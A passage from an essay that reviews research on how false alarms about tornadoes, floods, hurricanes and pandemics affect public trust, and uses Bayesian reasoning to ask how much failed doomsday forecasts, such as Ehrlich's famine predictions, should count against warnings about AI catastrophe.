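Even when the tornado hit, it missed 99.97% of the county. A separate study of southern residents, which Lim and colleagues cite, found that some counted any siren without a clearly present tornado as a false alarm, a standard that would make almost every warning false.

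Forecasters now warn a smaller area near the storm, which cut the warned area by 70% to 75% in tests. As a result, fewer people hear warnings of tornadoes that pass nowhere near them. This may do more for public trust than slightly lowering the official false alarm ratio.

### Floods and hurricanes

Most people surveyed in Denver tolerated false alarms about flash floods. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, analyzed 419 replies to a mail survey of people living in or beside the city's floodplains. Of those who replied, 78% wanted more warnings even if this meant more false alarms or close calls. Only 23% agreed that they would trust later warnings less after one or two false alarms or close calls. The youngest group, aged 18 to 35, was the most likely to agree, at 32%, compared with 10% of people over 75.

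The survey probably exaggerates that tolerance. Only 16.5% of the people who received it replied, and those who did may care more about floods than those who didn't. The first question began by reminding respondents that flash floods are difficult to predict, which encourages a tolerant answer. The second asked about "one or two" false alarms, far fewer than people in many tornado counties have experienced. Barnes notes that people may not do what they say they would.

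Barnes also describes an earlier study in which emergency managers said that false alarms reduced the public's confidence but not their own. Officials may therefore hold back warnings because they underestimate the public's tolerance for false alarms.

Hurricanes provide a better test because evacuating is much more trouble than going to the basement. In 1996 officials ordered people to evacuate parts of South Carolina before Hurricane Bertha and again before Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina and missed most of South Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents afterwards, and according to Barnes, the two needless evacuations did not discourage people from evacuating again. Residents said an official order would be only one of the things they considered next time, along with their personal circumstances and other sources of weather information.

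This may be partly because people can watch a hurricane on television for days and see why officials were worried. If it turns away, they can still tell that the danger was real. Tornado warnings leave much less time for this, and a warning about the distant future may give people nothing to watch. Two evacuations are also too few to show how people would respond after ten.

### After the 2009 flu pandemic

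In June 2009, the World Health Organization declared H1N1 flu a pandemic, and governments bought vaccine for much of their populations. The virus spread around the world and probably killed hundreds of thousands of people, but it was far milder than planners had feared. Many people, especially in Europe, concluded that officials had exaggerated the threat.

If the episode damaged trust in health authorities, we would expect fewer people to follow their advice afterwards. Fewer did in France, where the share of older and chronically ill people who got the seasonal flu vaccine fell from about 60% in the winter of the pandemic to about 52% the next winter, and stayed low for years. In the United States, flu vaccination in the whole population rose slightly, from about 41% to 43%.

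Neither change proves much about false alarms. French people had also argued about the safety of the new pandemic vaccine and the government's organization of the campaign, and either could have discouraged them from getting vaccinated. In 2010, American health officials began recommending a yearly flu shot for almost everyone, which would have raised the figure even if some people had lost trust. People also skip vaccination because they are busy or not worried about flu, so it is an imperfect measure of trust.

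The French case is nevertheless a reason not to rely too heavily on studies of tornadoes and hurricanes. Taking shelter unnecessarily wastes half an hour, but people who accept a new vaccine that they turn out not to need may feel that the authorities exposed them to a risk. In 1976, American vaccinations against a swine flu that never spread harmed some recipients. False alarms may well reduce trust more when people resent what officials asked them to do.

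### What observational data cannot settle

Nobody assigns false alarms to places at random, so researchers can't be sure that false alarms cause the differences they find. According to Trainor and colleagues, forecasters consider the local population and buildings, as well as the weather, when they decide whether to warn. A forecaster might reasonably warn on weaker evidence in an area with many mobile homes. That area would then have more false alarms and more deaths, even if everyone there took every warning seriously. Simmons and Sutter controlled for the number of mobile homes, but they couldn't control for everything forecasters know about an area.

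These studies also observe each person only once, so they can't show whether someone who took shelter last spring didn't this spring after three false alarms, or whether one real tornado made people take the sirens seriously again. Trainor and colleagues suggest surveying people before and after events and tracking the order in which hits, false alarms and misses occur.

These studies also cover a limited range of experience. People in tornado country hear many false alarms, but they also see destroyed houses on the local news and know the danger is real. People who hear predictions of worldwide famine or human extinction have never seen one come true. A community whose warnings had all been false for fifty years might behave quite differently. The closest cases are the counties in the southeastern surveys where every warning was false, but their record covered only five years, and real tornadoes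 were still striking nearby.

A researcher could isolate the effect of false alarms by choosing at random who receives them, but no weather service could do that with real storms.

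## Experiments on false alarms, forecasts and trust

Laboratory researchers can assign false alarms at random and then give everyone the same new warning, but the threats they use are usually small or imaginary.

### Threats that were called off

In his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz describes experiments in which he warned people that they would get an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. He measured their fear through signs such as heart rate. People reacted to the later warning with less fear, which he called the false alarm effect.

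In some versions people could also protect themselves. Three successive warnings gave them three minutes to act, but most who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of the decision explained how protective behavior was related to fear, so in the next experiment he changed the instructions to put people under time pressure.

Breznitz (1986), in *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age*, wrote that fear and protective behavior often do not go together, since some frightened people do nothing and some calm people take precautions. Someone who reacts with less fear after a false alarm may therefore still heed the next warning.

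### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied decisions instead of fear. The full details are in the dissertation by LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. They asked 388 psychology students to manage a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 virtual nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in virtual money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. To lose as little as possible on average, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least:

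1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20%

Most students also got advice from a computer program. For some, it advised salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, and for others the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. Freezing temperatures occurred on 18 nights for everyone, so a higher threshold meant fewer false alarms but more misses:

| Threshold for advice to salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Misses | Trust (1 to 6) | Expected cost per night |
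|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Students trusted the forecasts less when there were more false alarms. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.43 points, a little under half a standard deviation. The students with the most false alarms also made the most expensive decisions, though this may be partly because the advice based on the 10% threshold was poor.

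Students who trusted the forecasts more did not always follow the advice more often. LeClerc scored the effect of the advice by comparing how often students did what the program advised with how often students who received no advice made the same choices. A score of 1.00 means that the advice made no difference. Students whose program had a 20% or 30% threshold scored about 1.16, but those with a 40% threshold scored 1.00, although they trusted the forecasts most. Surveys that ask only about trust may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do.

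Half of the advised students also saw the chance of freezing each night, and this helped them more than a modest cut in false alarms did. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved about $16 a night, which could easily have been chance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved about $59:

$1,049.55 − $1,033.36 ≈ $16

$1,049.55 − $991.00 ≈ $59

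Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more often, with a score of 1.20 instead of 1.11. LeClerc concludes that the benefit of stating the probability was much stronger than the cry-wolf effect. That conclusion depends on the comparison, because the false alarm ratios in the experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%. Among all advised students, those with a 30% threshold did $44 a night better than those with a 10% threshold, almost as much as the $50 average benefit of seeing the probability.

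PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) presented the result as showing how "the public" responds to storm warnings. The participants were students, averaging about 19 years old, who played for course credit and a small cash prize. Economists who ran a similar game also found that stating the probability was better at getting people to take precautions, while firm advice was better at getting them to take none. They thought the false certainty of firm warnings made those warnings more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect.

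Giving people probabilities can also make them less careful. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, the penalty for not salting the roads before a freeze was $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. When it was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only the expected temperature, presumably because 20% sounded low. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers stay in bed for the same reason and the wolf eats them. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% face this problem too, since an honest estimate that alarms them may reassure everyone else.

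### Do explanations help?

One chapter of *Cry Wolf* is about trying to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm. LeClerc tested a related idea by explaining why a good warning system produces false alarms. Some students learned the arithmetic behind the program's advice. Others read an analogy to tossing a coin, which explained that following the advice would sometimes waste money on a particular night but pay off in the long run. Neither explanation improved students' decisions or trust. They rated their trust at 2.41 with the arithmetic, 2.37 with the coin analogy and 2.40 with no explanation.

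This seems to conflict with *False Alarms and Near Misses*, which suggests that agencies can reduce skepticism and build trust by being transparent. But a general explanation is different from seeing the cause of a particular false alarm. In a study LeClerc cites, drivers were more tolerant of false alarms from a car's warning system when they could recognize the cause. In laboratory experiments with automated alarms, people who could check whether an alarm was genuine ignored far fewer alarms. Coastal residents who watch a hurricane turn away can see why officials ordered them to evacuate, whereas LeClerc's students had only the experimenter's word that the false alarms were reasonable.

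This may explain why defenders of *The Limits to Growth* have had so little success in pointing out that its scenarios were conditional. Most of their audience has no way to check the rule they are explaining.

### Ten seasons of forecasts

A larger and more recent experiment gives a clearer estimate of the cry-wolf effect. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom online. Each played ten "seasons" and started each one with 500 points, worth £5. A forecast gave the chance of an extreme climate that season, with a warning if the chance was 60% or more. Players without protection lost all their points in an extreme season.

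Participants then offered from 0 to 500 points for full protection. The computer drew a random price, and those who had offered at least that much got protection at that price. Since a higher offer did not raise the price, people had no reason to understate what protection was worth to them. Only one season, chosen at random, counted toward their pay.

The researchers gave a third of the participants accurate forecasts. They gave another third forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, and the rest forecasts that often understated it. They did not tell anyone how accurate the forecasts were. In the tenth season, everyone received accurate forecasts, so any difference in what people offered must have come from their experience in the first nine:

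| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a miss | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% | 330 | 170 |
| Exaggerated risk | 48% | 14% | 305 | 170 |
| Understated risk | 13% | 47% | 349 | 202 |

After a warning, people who had experienced many false alarms offered 25 points (about 8%) less than people who had received accurate forecasts, a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations. In seasons without a warning, both groups offered 170 points.

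The effect of false alarms lasted, however. Those in the first three seasons reduced people's final offers about as much as those in the last three, while misses had a larger effect when they were recent. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so its result is less certain than the main one, but it agrees with an earlier salting experiment in which students who lost trust in bad forecasts didn't regain it when the forecasts improved.

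The forecast probability affected participants' offers more than the record of false alarms did. They offered more when the stated chance of an extreme season was higher, and those who had seen many false alarms raised their offers almost as steeply as everyone else.

Arguably, these people should have discounted the warnings much more than they did. For participants with exaggerated forecasts, an extreme season followed 35 out of every 83 warnings. For participants with accurate forecasts, it followed 38 out of every 51. Someone who judged the warnings only by that record, and cared only about the average payoff, would offer:

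500 × 38 ÷ 51 ≈ 373 points after an accurate warning

500 × 35 ÷ 83 ≈ 211 points after an exaggerated one

The difference is 162 points, more than six times the 25 points that separated the two groups. Nine seasons are too few to learn a rate precisely, so it was sensible to give the stated probability some weight. Still, people in this experiment underreacted to false alarms, whereas the usual worry about the cry-wolf effect is that they overreact.

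### Uncertainty and fear in public warnings

People who hear climate warnings usually have to judge whether to believe a scientist, and don't make repeated decisions that they can check. In Howe, MacInnis and colleagues' *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), a nationally representative sample of Americans read predictions of sea level rise. Those who were given the best and worst cases as well as the most likely outcome trusted the scientists more and were more willing to accept the message. Adding only the worst case did not help.

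The benefit disappeared when the text also said that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. People seem to welcome uncertainty with limits but not an admission that the limits are unknown. Warnings about AI often need to make that admission. Informed people put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to above 90%, and a range that wide is unlikely to reassure anyone. Forecasts that give honest ranges may also reach fewer people, since Rode and Fischbeck found that predictions mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online.

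Jenkins, Harris and Lark's *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019) found that when an event forecasters had called unlikely happened, they lost the least credibility if they had stated its chance as a number. This fits LeClerc's result, and the situation is closer than the salting game to that of a scientist with a reputation to lose. But the study tested forecasts that made an event sound too unlikely, which is the opposite of Ehrlich's mistake.

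None of the experiments described here directly tested the argument from past failures. To do that, researchers would need to show some people a failed prediction of catastrophe, show others something unrelated, and then measure how much each group believed a new warning. Such an experiment would be cheap to run online, and it should include several kinds of failure. People might reasonably doubt Ehrlich's next famine forecast without doubting someone else's, and researchers could test whether they also doubt a computer scientist who warns about AI.

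Researchers have tested whether frightening messages backfire even when no earlier warning has failed. In Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), students read an article about global warming that ended by describing either devastating consequences or possible solutions. The dire ending increased skepticism about global warming among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, while the hopeful ending reduced skepticism. The study was small, with 97 students in the first experiment and 45 people in a second.

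A much larger study, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues' *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message that aroused negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. None of the eleven increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it. Frightening messages may therefore help a warning spread without getting people to do anything difficult about it.

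In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how headlines about AI affect people's concerns. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests people were still receptive to such warnings, though the experiments did not test a second warning after a first had failed.

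### From weather to catastrophe

The cry-wolf effect is easiest to recognize when warnings come from one source and people quickly find out that they were false. In Carnation, Washington, dam-failure sirens have repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for residents, but "nobody's coming up". One resident told the magazine that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

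Warnings about climate or AI come from many people who disagree, and the predicted dates may be decades away. LeClerc's students learned the outcome 60 times in one sitting, whereas someone who hears a forecast for 2030 will learn its outcome once, and someone who hears one for 2100 will probably never learn it. The researchers also showed everyone the full record, but in public debate people may hear only of the failures that political opponents have collected, or only of the successes that supporters remember. People must also decide whose failures count against whom, and party loyalty may influence that decision more than any false alarm ratio does. Neither the salting game nor the British experiment tested this, because neither involved political parties.

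Bushfire warnings are somewhat closer to this situation because officials issue them months ahead. The Bushfire Cooperative Research Centre calls Mackie's *Is Warning Fatigue Real?* the first reported empirical study of warning fatigue for such disasters. Mackie found that the fatigue was real and led people to dismiss warnings and underestimate their risk. But the centre's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* reports that fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell. It should have risen if each unfulfilled warning simply added to people's fatigue.

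False alarms about a catastrophe can also leave people more afraid. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. UC Irvine (2019) reports that many people's fear and anxiety lingered for days after officials said there was no missile. This doesn't show whether they would take cover the next time, since fear doesn't always lead to protective action.

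People may also ignore a warning of catastrophe for reasons unrelated to false alarms. In his 1986 paper, Breznitz noted that people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three, yet did almost nothing about it. He thought they moved through several kinds of denial, telling themselves first that the danger didn't concern them, then that there was still time, then that they would cope when it came, and finally that nothing they did would make a difference. He concluded that telling people more about the horrors of nuclear war would only push them into more extreme denial. Breznitz admitted that much of this was speculation. But if he was right, public indifference to warnings about AI is poor evidence of an effect from earlier false alarms.

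The advice to state a probability is also harder to follow for unprecedented events. LeClerc designed another version of the salting game in which some students learned how much greater the odds of extreme cold were than on a typical winter night. If the forecast gives a 35% chance, and such cold occurred on 400 of the past 10,000 nights, the odds are about 13 times greater:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (400 ÷ 9,600) ≈ 12.9

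LeClerc hoped this would make an unlikely but dangerous event sound serious enough to prepare for. The calculation needs a record of past events, and there is no such record for human extinction.

The probabilities in the salting game also deserved the students' trust. The average forecast gave a 29% chance of freezing, and it froze on 30% of nights. Nobody can check a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by counting how often one happens. People may still rely on such a number, as the British participants did with probabilities that had misled them for nine seasons.

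## Whether an earlier failure counts against a new warning

False alarms make people discount later warnings, though usually not by much. Whether this is justified depends on how strongly the earlier failure counts as evidence against the new warning, which can be weighed using Bayes' rule.

The rule uses odds. If a warning has a 75% chance of being false, the odds against it are 3 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after someone learns something relevant:

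posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds beforehand and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. When the evidence is an old failed warning, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = chance of the old failure if the new warning is false ÷ chance of the old failure if the new warning is true

If the old failure was equally likely whether the new warning is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the new warning is true don't change. An old failure therefore counts against a new warning only if the failure would be more likely when the new warning is false than when it is true.

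The failure of Paul Ehrlich's prediction of famine in the 1970s is, by itself, almost no evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. Indian farmers would have planted Mexican wheat whether or not AI was going to be dangerous fifty years later. The prediction would therefore have failed either way, and the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. Ehrlich's failure bears on the AI warning only if something connects the two.

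### Speaker, method and type of claim

Two warnings can share a speaker, a method or assumption, or only a broad type of claim, such as "catastrophe is coming". Some invented figures show how much each connection might matter to someone who starts out 50% confident in a new warning:

| What the new warning shares with Ehrlich's famine forecast | Chance of the 1970s failure if the new warning is true | Chance of it if the new warning is false | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
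|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker and the assumptions | 30% | 90% | 3 | 25% |
| An assumption only | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Only an alarming conclusion | 88% | 90% | 1.02 | 49% |

People can argue about the exact figures, but the ranking is fairly safe.

In 2018 Ehrlich told an interviewer that the collapse of civilization within decades was a "near certainty". The blog post *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (April 2018) argues that his earlier mistake does not prove him wrong now but is a good reason for skepticism, since he may be relying on the same false premises. If people were as bad at adapting as he assumed, the famine he predicted for the 1970s would probably have come. His newer evidence should also be examined, and the post finds it poor. For example, he said that toxic chemicals were making children less intelligent, but average IQ scores have risen by about 3 points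 a decade.

Ehrlich gave another reason to discount his forecasts. In Retro Report's short documentary *Population Bomb*, he admits that he "expressed more certainty" because he was trying to get people to act. His stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to how likely he thought something was, on any subject, though his admission has no bearing on how confident anyone else is.

The failure also counts, though less, against other people who reason as Ehrlich did. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow food. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on the history blog ACOUP, explains that farming societies seemed permanent to Malthus because he could look back no further than the Romans. Exponential growth overtakes any gain in production given infinite time, but farming societies of that kind lasted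 only a finite time. Ehrlich made a similar mistake, and so did anyone who read the oil table in *The Limits to Growth* as a forecast.

Some AI forecasts also extend a trend and assume that nothing will interrupt it, so it's fair to ask what might. But progress in 2026 ran ahead of most forecasts, and that is better evidence about the assumption than wheat yields are. Projections of global temperature rest mainly on physics and have their own record, so Ehrlich's failure is very weak evidence about them.

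Losing faith in an argument for catastrophe should not take anyone's estimate to zero. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the point about reassuring arguments. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance only if the report's argument is sound, and it might contain a mistake:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

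If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistaken, and the chance of disaster is then 1 in 1,000, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same formula works for alarming arguments. Say an argument gives a 50% chance of disaster, the background chance without it is 2%, and you are 60% sure the argument is sound:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 2% ≈ 31%

If a related forecast then fails and your confidence in the argument drops to 20%, the chance of disaster is:

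0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% ≈ 12%

Even a complete refutation of the warning would leave your estimate of the danger at 2%. Refuting a warning only removes one reason to think the danger is large, though critics often act as if they had shown that it doesn't exist.

An earlier failure is only weak evidence against a new warning if all they share is an alarming conclusion. It still counts a little, because some people may simply be gloomy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that people who expect more danger from engineered diseases also expect more from AI and nuclear weapons. That could be reasonable, since AI might help someone make a disease, but the pattern also appears for catastrophes that seem to have nothing to do with AI. The paper suggests that excessively pessimistic people may be more likely to study catastrophes and so become the experts people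 consult. This is a decent reason to lower expert estimates a little in general. The correlation doesn't show how much to lower them, because it would look the same if the optimists were the ones in error.

When people act to avert a predicted harm, its absence also has a likelihood ratio of about 1. *Prediction Fallacy* (2024) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The passenger warns that everyone will die, and the driver turns. After the turn, they would have survived whether the warning was true or false.

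### The coffee argument

People who compare fear of AI with old fears of coffee link the two only by the broad type of claim, since they don't claim that the same person or method was behind both. Alexander attacked the comparison on Astral Codex Ten in 2024 by using the same reasoning to argue that because someone once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish, AI is a fish.

He tried to find a better argument underneath. One possibility was that technologies rarely go wrong, but people make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Another was that the world never ends, but those alarms predicted mass death, not the end of the world, and mass death does happen, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One of his readers objected that nobody predicted these disasters long in advance, so they are little evidence that long-range forecasts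 are reliable.

Alexander realized that he sometimes argued this way too. He had admired a story that the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had taken it as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But like the coffee argument, it uses one occasion when people were wrong to suggest that they are wrong again. He conceded that a single case shouldn't prove anything, since you can be very confident that you won't win the lottery even though somebody did.

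Others on the same side have gone further. *Memetic Judo #1*, an activist's list of replies to people who bring up doomsday prophets, puts AI in a category with nuclear and environmental threats and concludes that we should assume the danger is real by default. The activist does not notice that this is the coffee argument with a category that favors their own side.

The best reply to Alexander is that coffee is one example of a general habit. Algon33, before questioning this argument, states it in full as the claim that people fear any change, there have always been many prophets of doom, and the world has thrived anyway. One of Alexander's readers proposed a narrower rule, that most threats don't come true when the people promoting them gain from being believed. The typical case is a stranger who frightens you about lightning and then offers to sell you a lightning rod.

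Another reader explained the logic with Plato's supposed complaint about the youth of Athens. If old people in every century describe the young in the same words, we probably learn more from the description about being old than about the young. Others pointed out that the popular quotation is fake, and that one quotation would not establish the pattern anyway. The reasoning is still sound, because an alarm that people raise whether or not there is danger is not evidence of danger.

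It is not evidence of safety either. Suppose a country adopts 100 new technologies and 10 of them turn out to be seriously harmful. People raise the alarm about 9 of the harmful ones and 72 of the 90 harmless ones. The chance that a technology is harmful, given an alarm, is then:

9 ÷ (9 + 72) ≈ 11%

Eight out of nine alarms were false, and a new alarm tells you almost nothing. But you should still think there's a 10% chance of harm, because that was the base rate before anyone said a word. If people had raised the alarm about only 18 of the harmless technologies, the answer would be quite different:

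9 ÷ (9 + 18) ≈ 33%

To show that people worry about everything, someone would therefore have to count the harmless things nobody worried about, which no critic's list includes. They would also have to count the harms that people ignored until late, such as Alexander's examples of tobacco and leaded gasoline. The existing counts of past warnings can't supply either number, because the researchers started from the warnings. Alexander thinks that nobody has done a proper count, that it may be impossible, and that insisting on one would rule out most public argument.

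Any such count should also distinguish between the kinds of people giving the warnings. A reader suggested that important people often panic about subjects they know little about, but that this doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. The lightning-rod rule also fits an executive with AI to sell better than it fits a professor. A hand-picked example should be discounted just as a hand-picked list should. As Alexander says, if someone has gone looking for reasons why Russia will win a war, hearing from them that it has good tanks should barely change your mind.

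### Forty-eight failures in forty-eight tries

Rode and Fischbeck's 48 expired climate predictions at least came from a search with a stated method. If they are a fair sample of predictions of catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next one will come true:

(successes + 1) ÷ (tries + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (48 + 2) = 1/50

The answer is 2% instead of zero because 48 failures can't prove that success is impossible.

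The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before seeing any results, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. This is generous, since very few people would guess that a typical prediction of apocalypse has an even chance of coming true. Starting with less confidence in such predictions would bring the answer below 2%.

The rule also assumes that the 48 were separate tries, although some of them overlapped. If there were really only six different disasters among them, the estimate becomes:

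(0 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 12.5%

Counting earlier failures against a new warning assumes that the new warning belongs in the same group as the earlier ones. A warning that uses a new method or concerns a different danger may not. A statement that something has a 10% chance of happening also differs from a prediction that it will happen. The answer therefore depends in good part on which forecasts are grouped together.

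Even when all the assumptions hold, 2% is only the starting probability, and specific evidence can raise it. A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. If a new warning comes with evidence that is 20 times more likely if the warning is true than if it is false, the odds become 20 to 49, a probability of about 29%. A skeptic applying Bayes' rule therefore has to examine the new evidence and can't stop at 2%.

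### The patient who survived 500 mg

So far each failure has counted against later warnings, at least slightly. But sometimes a failure makes the danger look less likely overall while also making it look more likely at the next step.

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander's other essay on the subject, tells the story of a patient who wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against higher doses, but the patient takes 250 mg and 500 mg and survives both. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

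To put numbers on the story, suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless. If it isn't, there is some fatal dose, equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. A patient who takes 500 mg of a dangerous drug then has a 75% chance of surviving, so after that dose the belief that the drug is harmless should be:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 57%

The first 500 mg carried a risk of 0.5 × 500 ÷ 2,000 = 12.5%. After it, there is a 43% chance that the drug is dangerous, and the fatal dose must lie somewhere in the remaining 1,500 mg. The risk of going up another 500 mg is:

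0.43 × 500 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 14.3%

Here is what happens if the patient keeps going:

| Highest dose survived | Belief that the drug is harmless | Risk of the next 500 mg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12.5% |
| 500 mg | 57% | 14.3% |
| 1,000 mg | 67% | 16.7% |
| 1,500 mg | 80% | 20% |
| 2,000 mg | 100% | 0% |

The patient is right that the drug looks safer after each dose. But survival also rules out the lower fatal doses, so the remaining danger is concentrated in fewer possible doses. If the patient stops listening to the doctor because the earlier warnings didn't come true, he does so just as the next dose becomes riskier.

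The result depends on the danger having a threshold that the patient is approaching. If each 500 mg increase of a dangerous drug instead had the same 25% chance of killing the patient, the risk of the next increase would fall from 12.5% to 10.7% after the patient survived one. Alexander illustrates this distinction with Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so Penny's failures should count against her.

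How much earlier failures count against a new warning depends on how confident the earlier predictions were. Alexander supposes that Penny sees a 90% chance of dictatorship under a Republican president, while you consider the chance negligible. If you give her view equal weight, your estimate is 45%. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, it should fall to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, you would have learned very little. He makes the same point about the weapons the United States sent to Ukraine. Suppose you start with even odds between two theories, one in which each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike and one in which it has no chance. Sending three types without a strike only lowers your belief in the first theory to 48.5%.

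Some of Alexander's readers objected that he was assuming what he needed to prove, because every drug is fatal at some dose, but people disagree about whether AI will ever become dangerous. One of them imagined a game of guessing a number between 1 and 100. If you guess 99 and hear "higher", the number must be 100, unless it was never in the range. Someone who gave the out-of-range possibility a 0.1% chance at the start should now give it about 9%. So failed warnings do count against the claim that danger is inevitable, though slowly. In the table above they count fully by 2,000 mg, and a doctor who keeps warning after that, or keeps moving the top of the range to 4,000 mg and 8,000 mg, deserves the patient's contempt.

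Alexander thinks AI resembles the drug, because the models keep getting more powerful and it would be surprising if they never became dangerous. That is plausible, but nobody knows where the range ends or what to measure it in. His readers suggested time, computing power and quantity of training data. One reader also argued that defenders who have practiced with slightly weaker systems could stop a person using a stronger one, so the risk might not rise with each step. The drug story is therefore most useful against the claim that past safety proves the next model safe, but it doesn't show how dangerous that model is.

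### How many years without the end?

Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and a former student of Ehrlich's, organized an event at which 60 people went hungry in public to make the predicted famine feel real. He later changed his mind. In the documentary, he asked how many years without the predicted disaster it should take to change a forecaster's mind, a question Pessimists Archive used against Yudkowsky.

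The answer depends on how the warning spreads its probability over time. A reader of Alexander's gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and considers every day equally likely. One quiet day should hardly worry this person. After 990 quiet days, the chance that the event is still coming is:

(0.99 × 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 50%

As with the drug, the chance that it will happen the next day has meanwhile risen from 0.1% to 5%. If it hasn't happened by the end of day 1,000, the prediction is false.

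Ehrlich set such a deadline when he said on television that the end would come within 15 years, meaning an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. Pulitzer Center's *The Unrealized Horrors of Population Explosion* (2015) dates the remark to 1970, while the caption in the documentary gives 1979, so the deadline passed in either 1985 or 1994. Asked about it decades later, Ehrlich replied that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person. But he had given the 15-year figure to a general television audience.

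He could have avoided being wrong by giving no date, at a price. Imagine a forecaster who is 90% sure of a collapse at some point in the next 1,000 years, with every year equally likely. After 56 quiet years, confidence should still be about 89.5%, so this forecaster can go on warning more or less forever. But the chance of a collapse in the first decade was only:

0.9 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9%

A warning that allows a long time for the disaster to happen is harder to prove wrong, but it loses most of its urgency. People who say "soon" when they want attention and "eventually" when the date has passed are trying to keep the urgency without the risk of being proved wrong.

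Some warners are honest but don't know when a thing will happen. Alexander mentions the pundits who kept wrongly predicting Fidel Castro's death. Their mistakes were no reason to think him immortal, and his chance of dying in any given year kept rising with age. If he had still been alive at 150, that would have been a reason to wonder. Actuarial tables show when a person's survival becomes surprising. Geologists can likewise give rough rates for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions without naming a year, and other people can check those rates against the rocks.

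Warnings about AI have no such table, and one reader complained that the most alarming ones resemble the gospel verse "But of that day and hour knoweth no man". Some do have time limits, though. The AI Futures Project's new forecast can be tested by January 2028, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepted a looser limit of ten years. Outside AI, the recalibrated World3 model can be tested in the late 2030s. Yudkowsky gives no date, so he can't expect the passing years to persuade anyone.

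### What survivors can see

Rode and Fischbeck noted that nobody could record a correct prediction of human extinction. People therefore only see such warnings fail. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, uses this point against people who cite old prophecies, and remarks that, for all we know, doomsday preachers "may be great at their job".

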